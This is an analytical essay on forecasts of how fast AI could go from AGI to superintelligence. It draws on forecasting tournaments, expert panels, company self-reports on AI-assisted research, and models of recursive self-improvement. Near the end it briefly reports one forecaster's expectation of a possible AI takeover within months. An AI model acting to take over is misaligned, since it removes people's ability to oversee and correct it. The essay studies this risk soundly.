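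The month-long projects were more informative, at least to the superforecasters. An increase from 8% to 18% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. A superforecaster who would raise their estimate this much if AI reached the milestone should also lower it if AI fails. For example, if they give AI a 30% chance of succeeding at the projects, failure should lower their estimate from 8% to about 4%.

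METR concludes that the month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The medians support this, since the gap between them shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But nearly all the change comes from one side, and with so few participants, one or two different people could have changed the result. METR also calls some of the summary figures fragile, because answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

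The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use halving or doubling in a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates on the assumption that progress became three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. Most experts thought a threefold acceleration would imply AGI. The superforecasters were split and doubted that even AGI would quickly overcome physical limits and human intervention.

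### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

METR's participants said what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tested whether arguments could change people's minds in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They worked through four stages, discussing the questions in teams, and could win money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

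Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the results for two questions about advanced AI. One was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. The other was when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems typical of job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

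| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median year for the system that passes all four tests | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

These estimates came after months of discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, an outside account, explains that the organizers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and reach a consensus. The two groups exchanged millions of words but did not converge, and they disagreed most on the questions about AI.

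The teams' summaries suggest one reason. One team traced its disagreement about the date of AGI mainly to whether members projected recent trends forward or took a longer view. Those who projected recent trends cited the impressive models of the previous year or two, while the others noted that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. Both sides had their facts right, but neither could show which period was the better guide. People who had already considered the other side's main argument also had no good reason to change their estimate on hearing it again.

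Low participation makes the AGI figures less reliable than the size of the tournament suggests. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom, and just five of those experts specialized in AI. Forecasting also ended in 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the forecasts are weak evidence of what the same people would answer now.

The tournament asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. It had no question about the time from AGI to superintelligence, and this was the closest. The median superforecaster gave this growth a 2.75% chance and the median expert gave it 19%. At 15% a year, output would double in five years, whereas Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff involves doubling in one. A one-year doubling would also count as growth above 15%, so neither group should consider a fast takeoff of his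 kind this century more likely than its median.

A forecaster who gave both of the superforecasters' medians and thought only AGI could cause such growth would put the chance of that growth below 4% if AGI arrives this century (0.0275 ÷ 0.748). Under the same assumption, a forecaster who gave both of the experts' medians would put it at 22%. The two differ much more about what AGI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive by 2100. This is evidence that superforecasters expected a slower takeoff, but only in the economic sense, because AI could become superintelligent in months while output grew slowly, or a catastrophe could prevent the growth.

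The experts' figure is also unstable. The five AI experts who answered both the tournament question and a later questionnaire gave a median of 25% in the tournament. All 23 AI experts who completed the questionnaire gave a median of 5% for the same event.

In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the later questionnaire, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, even though that allowed twenty more years. The questionnaire defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. Far more superforecasters answered the questionnaire, so the lower number could reflect either the stricter definition or the different mix of people.

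### Pairing sceptics with the concerned

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive form of persuasion, called adversarial collaboration. It had 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk work with 11 who were concerned about it to find the source of their disagreement. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields.

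In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of about 200. To reach the concerned group's estimate, a sceptic would need roughly four independent pieces of evidence, each four times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. So it is not surprising that two months of discussion failed to bring the groups into agreement.

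Part of the dispute is about timing. According to *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. If a sceptic put that chance at 20% and the risk were the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe before 2100 would be about 1.7%, or 14 times the sceptics' median. A sceptic who holds both the 20% forecast and the median forecast for 2100 must therefore expect most of the danger to come after this century.

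A sceptic could expect this because AGI will come late, because it will improve slowly enough for people to correct mistakes, or because people will control it well at first. Only the second reason concerns takeoff speed, and an estimate of the probability of catastrophe doesn't show which of the three reasons the sceptic has.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides some evidence that speed matters to this dispute. The researchers used several language models to extract the arguments guests made in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts or whether extinction would be bad.

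Koçak and colleagues compare the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people can manage catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to eventually modify themselves, and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure. The researchers trace the disagreement partly to different views on how fast AI's abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. A hard takeoff would leave much less time for the gradual approach LeCun describes. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

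### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel began in June 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the institute's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert puts the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians are 80% and 2047, so the two groups no longer differ much on the date.

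The dates are conditional on AGI happening this century, so a forecaster who gave the experts' median answer to every question would give AGI only a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065.

The definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could have such a system internally well before selling it, and panellists might then take months to agree on whether it qualified, so in a hard takeoff superintelligence could arrive before the panel had recognized AGI.

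The institute also asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive, which is again a question about a date. Another question, which it repeated after nine months, is somewhat more relevant to takeoff. It asked panellists to divide their probability among levels of a scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that ranks how important AI will be by 2040. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

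In 2026, experts gave Level 10 an average probability of 11%, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Someone who thinks a hard takeoff would quickly make AI as important as the rise of humans should consider a hard takeoff by 2040 no more likely than Level 10. This limit doesn't apply to anyone who expects the effects on the world to lag behind the takeoff.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, halving the gap between the groups. Nine months of events may have narrowed the gap more than the tournament's months of debate did, although the questions were different and the panel had no comparison group to isolate the cause. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

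In an earlier survey, in November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI research itself. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says it chose the questions because some experts believe AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. The institute asked for forecasts of things such an explosion might affect, not for the probability of an explosion.

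- The median expert expected the value per employee of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030, and to $32 million by 2040.
- The median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more, but only a 5% chance of this by the end of 2027.
- The median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to remain about 7% of new hires at large technology companies through 2040.

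These are forecasts of fairly gradual change. If the median expert thought an explosion before 2030 was the most likely outcome, they would presumably have expected companies' value to rise by more than 40% in five years. But someone who sees a 20% chance of an explosion could give the same central forecasts as someone who sees a 1% chance, so the medians don't show how much probability experts give to extreme outcomes.

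The panel's forecast was too low for at least one AI test. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems and earlier models had together solved 3, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest. Underestimating one test is evidence for earlier dates, but weak evidence about what happens after AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

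Murphy and colleagues calculate that 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty, so about half would remain even if the experts agreed on their central estimates. They also find few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, whereas Field and colleagues' interviews suggested that company researchers take explosive growth more seriously than academics do.

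### The disputed 23%

The panel's most widely quoted figure about speed was worded incorrectly. In the first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one.

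The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the institute asked experts what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best estimate of the rapid share is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 15, or about 23%.

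The institute corrected the wording, but that can't establish what people meant by their answers. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute defended its approach by saying that it can check a forecast of votes in 2030, while people may never agree on which scenario came true. titotal accepts this reason but thinks the institute should also have asked for the probability directly. That seems right, since most readers wanted to know that probability.

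Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option, and seeing this much progress labelled "slow" might have raised their other answers. One of the paper's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" covered anything below it. He added that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that he wouldn't use it to form a view about them.

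A larger problem for estimating takeoff is that the scenarios describe how capable AI will be in 2030, not how fast it will get from one level to another. Steady progress from 2025 that reached the rapid scenario by 2030 would count as rapid, but a leap from AGI to superintelligence within a week in 2035 would not. So even if the 23% had been a true probability, it would mainly have been a forecast of when AI will reach a given level.

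### Metaculus and the gap after weak AGI

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and revise them, has separate questions about "weak" AGI, which only has to pass a few specific tests, and a stronger form. According to Hadshar, on 31 October 2022 its forecasters gave weak AGI an even chance by 2028 and strong AGI an even chance by 2040. One tournament team noted that the median for weak AGI had moved six years earlier during 2022, and that the median for strong AGI had moved 15 years earlier in recent months. If those changes happened over roughly the same period, the gap between the two medians shrank by about nine years.

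This doesn't mean that forecasters expected a 12-year gap. Take three equally likely futures:

| Future | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2026 | 2045 | 19 years |
| Second | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Third | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2030 and 2045, 15 years apart, but the median gap is one year, so researchers have to ask people about the gap directly to learn what they think about it.

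Metaculus has a question on how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, but its starting point makes the answer hard to convert into a probability of a hard takeoff. A system could pass the tests for weak AGI while still being worse than people at much of their work, and developers might need years to bring it up to human level. If superintelligence came three years after weak AGI, those years could consist of 32 months of ordinary progress and a four-month hard takeoff. The answer therefore gives only a lower bound on the probability of a hard takeoff, as do forecasts that start from a superhuman coder.

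## Measurements of AI doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, so forecasters can check some of their assumptions against what happens there. Like Clark's forecast for the end of 2028, much of this evidence is about how soon AI will match human researchers. If AI wrote all of a company's code, AGI might be close, but superintelligence could still arrive three months or ten years after AGI.

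Three observations reveal more about speed:

- how much faster AI research goes with AI's help (uplift)
- how much uplift grows as models improve
- whether AI progress is accelerating, and whether AI is the cause

A feedback loop depends mostly on whether uplift grows. If uplift stayed at 1.5 through several generations of better models, AI would still be helping with research, but each improvement would not speed up the next.

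The pace of AI progress is an unreliable sign of whether AI self-improvement is compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, much as an epidemic can begin with a handful of cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips.

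### What each side expected

In a passage from 2008 quoted in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Yudkowsky expected AI to go "foom" on a timescale of "weeks or hours". The essay itself allows for periods of acceleration but argues that the feedback probably won't be explosive.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, who worked at OpenAI, expected something between the two. He thought tools such as ChatGPT were already speeding up AI research "barely, but noticeably", and that AGI would make it at least ten times as fast. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes a much larger acceleration, from twice the normal speed to 100 times within a few years, as very unlikely.

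These positions are hard to tell apart before AGI. Yudkowsky's jump could come without much warning, while the commenter's view and the idea of a soft takeoff both imply that research speeds up gradually first. A modest acceleration today is therefore evidence that the feedback loop exists, but it doesn't favour a sudden takeoff over a gradual one.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

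In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cite the new data as one reason for changing estimates of the horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. The horizon grows about 4.5-fold a year if it doubles every 5.5 months, and eightfold if it doubles every 4 months.

The doubling time shortened too early for the change to be the start of the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 2023 to 2025 as a time when staff used chatbots for tasks such as writing short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. Coding agents, which write and edit whole files themselves, came later. A more likely cause is the new training methods that Chan and colleagues describe, in which models attempt mathematics and coding problems and learn from whether they succeed.

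Since the change, new models have stayed close to the faster trend, as we would expect if a new training method had given a lasting but limited boost. If AI had been steadily speeding up its own development since 2024, we would expect doubling times to have kept getting shorter.

A shorter doubling time for AI time horizons wouldn't necessarily mean that research had accelerated. A person who can manage a two-week project can often manage a four-week one, so the horizon could double faster at the top of the scale while the underlying skills improved no faster than before. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best systems were already at about that limit, so the measure became unreliable just as AI started to do a substantial share of AI research.

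### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining results from many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on this index sped up once and then stayed steady, much like the time horizons.

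Ordinary growth in computation and algorithmic efficiency appears to explain this pace without an AI-driven acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. Estimates collected in the paper show training computation growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency growing threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 12 to 15 a year, which should add 16 to 18 points. The actual rise was slightly smaller. This check is rough because companies have published little about training computation since 2024.

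Sceptics of a fast takeoff would have predicted the steady rise, and so would believers who think the feedback loop becomes powerful only when AI can replace researchers altogether. The result is evidence mainly against the view that AI assistance would visibly accelerate the rise by the summer of 2026.

### What the companies report about themselves

The most striking evidence comes from the AI companies, which have a commercial interest in appearing advanced and choose which figures to publish.

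| Self-reported figure | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | Anthropic | About eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| How often AI made a better research decision than the human researcher | Anthropic | 50% for 2025 models, 64% in April 2026 |
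| Staff's estimate of their own productivity gain from AI | Anthropic | About fourfold in April 2026 |
| Share of research computing power used to run coding agents | OpenAI | 100-fold in about six months, reported in July 2026 |
| Daily spending on agents by the median researcher | OpenAI | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August |

Anthropic got the 26% figure by using its own models to rate how independently AI had done each piece of work. The figure doesn't measure how much AI sped up research. Research would go 1.35 times as fast if AI took over 26% of the work and people did the rest at their old speed, but 2.7 times as fast if AI also halved the time people needed for the rest.

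The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is fast, but both sides could have predicted it. Sceptics who expect AI to get stuck on the last few tasks would still expect it to take over the easier ones quickly, and 26% is too low to show whether it will get stuck.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress too, because AI may write longer programs or more programs of little value. Anthropic staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is closer to what a takeoff model needs, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

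Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which spending on agents levelled off at around $150 to $165 a day in early summer, then rose steeply. His best guess is that it rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, access to one better model roughly quadrupled researchers' spending on AI help. That would be some evidence that uplift grows as models improve, though spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

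OpenAI, unusually, set a target in advance. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expected AI "research interns" by September 2026 and that the company aimed for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, by which it meant AI that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

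This is a success for OpenAI's forecasters, though the measurements are the company's own. A person still had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). How useful the agents are depends on how long these interventions take. If half of a batch of eight-hour tasks each need 30 minutes of a researcher's time, one researcher can oversee 32 tasks in a working day, but only four if the interventions take four hours each. Failed tasks would lower both numbers.

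Reaching the goal on time suggests that full automation by 2028 is more plausible than it was, but doesn't indicate how fast AI would improve after that.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, try to measure the loop directly. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, and call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". It corresponds to an exponent p above 1 in the growth equation, which alone doesn't guarantee a takeoff within months.

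Their calculation multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, research staff and the stock of chips all roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last quantity, the number of points the index gains when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), is taken to be 6.5.

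The middle quantity then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the Epoch index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the new model had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct data on this quantity, so they make a rough estimate from Anthropic's survey. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. If uplift went from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

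On these figures, the loop has a bit more than half the required strength. It is probably weaker, because the fourfold gain applies to people's own work, and research also depends on experiments. By one estimate in the paper, researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong.

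A second method, which the paper describes but doesn't use for its headline result, also supports the sceptical view. Older studies imply that one more index point is equivalent to having about 15% to 30% more AI workers of the same ability. If companies spent a tenth of their research budgets on running AI workers, each point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Even at 30%, AI workers would need to account for about half of research spending before the loop could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the studies are out of date and used different tasks.

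### How firm the threshold is

A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors calls the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Changing only the assumed growth rate of algorithmic efficiency can reverse the result. The table applies the same formula to several estimates of that rate collected in the paper, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per index point |
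|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training; used in the paper) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to sustain the acceleration. Sustained acceleration would be hard to reconcile with the steady rise of the Epoch index, unless the loop had started too recently for its effects to show.

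The average over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If uplift rose from 1 to 1.3 over the first eight points and from 1.3 to 4 over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* makes a similar assumption, extrapolating from how long uplift minus 1 takes to double. Under that rule, going from an uplift of 1.1 to 1.2 takes as long as going from 2 to 3, so years of barely noticeable help can precede a rapid rise.

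OpenAI's rising use of agents further complicates the calculation. If agents already made up 5% of research spending, a 100-fold increase in six months would make research effort grow so much faster that the return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.7, unless algorithms also began to improve faster. The required gain per point would rise to 21%. So if a company keeps adding AI agents to its research and progress doesn't speed up, that is evidence against a strong loop. This evidence could take a while to appear, because researchers need time to turn new ideas into trained models.

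The paper's overall result is closer to what sceptics of a fast takeoff predicted, but it is also consistent with a fast takeoff in which AI's help becomes important only near full automation. According to the METR note, the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and doesn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Easy improvements and temporary spurts

AI might also speed up research for a while and then run out of improvements it can make. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but people still have to reach the high ones. More robots of the same height wouldn't help much, but a taller robot would start another burst of picking.

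METR tested this kind of work with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each. METR estimated that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours for each further 1% gain in speed, mostly because they spent so much time on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain costs about $2,500.

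METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimized heavily. The same money spent on human work would have produced about four percentage points of progress. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. Sceptics of a fast takeoff would have expected this because people had already found the easy improvements, but proponents could answer that the test covers a narrow problem and that the next models may do better.

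Cunningham and colleagues point out that a bottleneck can also end a spurt if AI improves one part of training but not another that uses much of the computing power. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. Code that already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its performance.

Other algorithms work only at large scale, which could stall a software explosion. In an extreme case described in the paper's appendix, AI researchers could invent much better algorithms overnight, but capabilities would stop improving until the company had enough chips to use them.

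A longer acceleration could still fall short of a hard takeoff if it affected only some skills. AI can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster or a proof is correct, so the loop might produce AI that is superhuman at programming and mathematics while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow skills is more likely in the near term, but they also think a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way of learning and so speed up progress everywhere else.

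### The September paper by Hinton, Bengio and others

Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, read the evidence as more favourable to an explosion. They agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but say newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They cite the analysis by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers are not independent measurements.

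Their more optimistic evidence concerns what happens after AI has taken over all the research. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for r, the returns to software research, in three subfields of AI. If r stayed in this range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

If the acceleration followed the growth equation, the first four years' worth of progress at today's pace would take about a year and a half, and the next four years' worth would take about two months. Whether this counts as a hard takeoff depends partly on when in this period AI reaches human level.

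An r above 1 is consistent with the finding that the loop is currently too weak. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop while people still do much of the work, so better AI adds only a little to total research effort. The estimates of r assume that AI does all the work. A forecaster could accept both and expect little acceleration until AI can do nearly all the work, and a great deal of acceleration after that.

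The estimates also assume that a shortage of chips won't stop the feedback loop in AI research. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it remains possible if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Nobody has settled which condition holds, and the present evidence is consistent with both.

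Chan and colleagues also cite examples of AI doing research well, including an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days. Both findings are mainly about how close AI is to replacing researchers.

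### A faster pace at Anthropic

By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a proportional scale, it makes Anthropic's progress 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Other causes, such as more staff or chips, would account for the remaining factor of about 1.15. At the ends of METR's range, AI would contribute a factor of 1.2 or 2.4. Lifland and colleagues calculate that an AI-driven acceleration of this size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

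This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has begun to matter. People who expected the loop to build gradually would have predicted it, but those who expected a chip shortage to cancel out most of AI's help would not. Someone who expected a sudden jump, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, might have predicted neither outcome.

The estimate applies to a single company, and its range includes accelerations too small to matter. It also needs a baseline for how fast Anthropic would have progressed otherwise. On the Epoch index, normal progress is about 2.5 points in two months, and a doubled pace would be 5 points. An error of a point or two in the latest scores could hide or create much of that difference, so confirming a change of pace takes longer than a few months.

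Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, previously gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

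Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that others should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described how fast their own work was going. He adds that small differences in the rate of acceleration can produce very different forecasts, and that past observations are noisy. He reports that Christiano, who long favoured gradual progress, now expects very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months.

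These are mostly changes in the expected date, although an early acceleration also makes a fast takeoff more plausible. If superintelligence requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as AGI, the transition would take four years at the pace implied by the Epoch index and two years at twice that pace. Progress would have to be ten times as fast for the transition to take less than five months.

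## How far such probabilities can be calibrated

It will soon be clear which of these forecasts had the right dates, but their probabilities for a hard takeoff are much harder to check. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, and nobody can score a forecast of what follows until it happens.

### What one outcome can reveal

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

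| Outcome after AGI | Score for a forecast of 5% | Score for a forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No hard takeoff | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Hard takeoff | 0.9025 | 0.64 |

Suppose one forecaster gives a hard takeoff a 5% probability and another gives it 20%. If no hard takeoff comes, that is only weak evidence that the first is the better forecaster, even though their Brier score is 16 times lower (lower is better). The two gave the actual outcome 95% and 80%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so someone who trusted them equally beforehand should now put 54% on the first being the better forecaster. Even if 20% was the right figure on the evidence available, the forecaster who said 5% would have an 80% chance of getting the better score.

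The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts of a fast takeoff only slightly. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects a score of 0.09 for forecasting 10%, 0.0925 for 5% and 0.1 for 20%. These differences are tiny compared with the effect of luck on a single outcome. AGI can first arrive only once, but it would take about 20 to 30 independent arrivals to build up a likelihood ratio of 20 between forecasts of 5% and 20%.

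*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under researchers' direction, describes the same problem for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It cites a study of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. It also warns that good calibration on short, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. Yet anyone judging takeoff forecasters now has to rely on short, precise questions or other indirect tests.

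### Records on resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
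| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The combined ratio in the experts' favour is probably much closer to 4 than to about 65, the product of the four ratios. Multiplying them would be correct only if the results were independent, but the same advances in language models raised all the scores.

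People inside the field made similar mistakes. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an OpenAI researcher recalls predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

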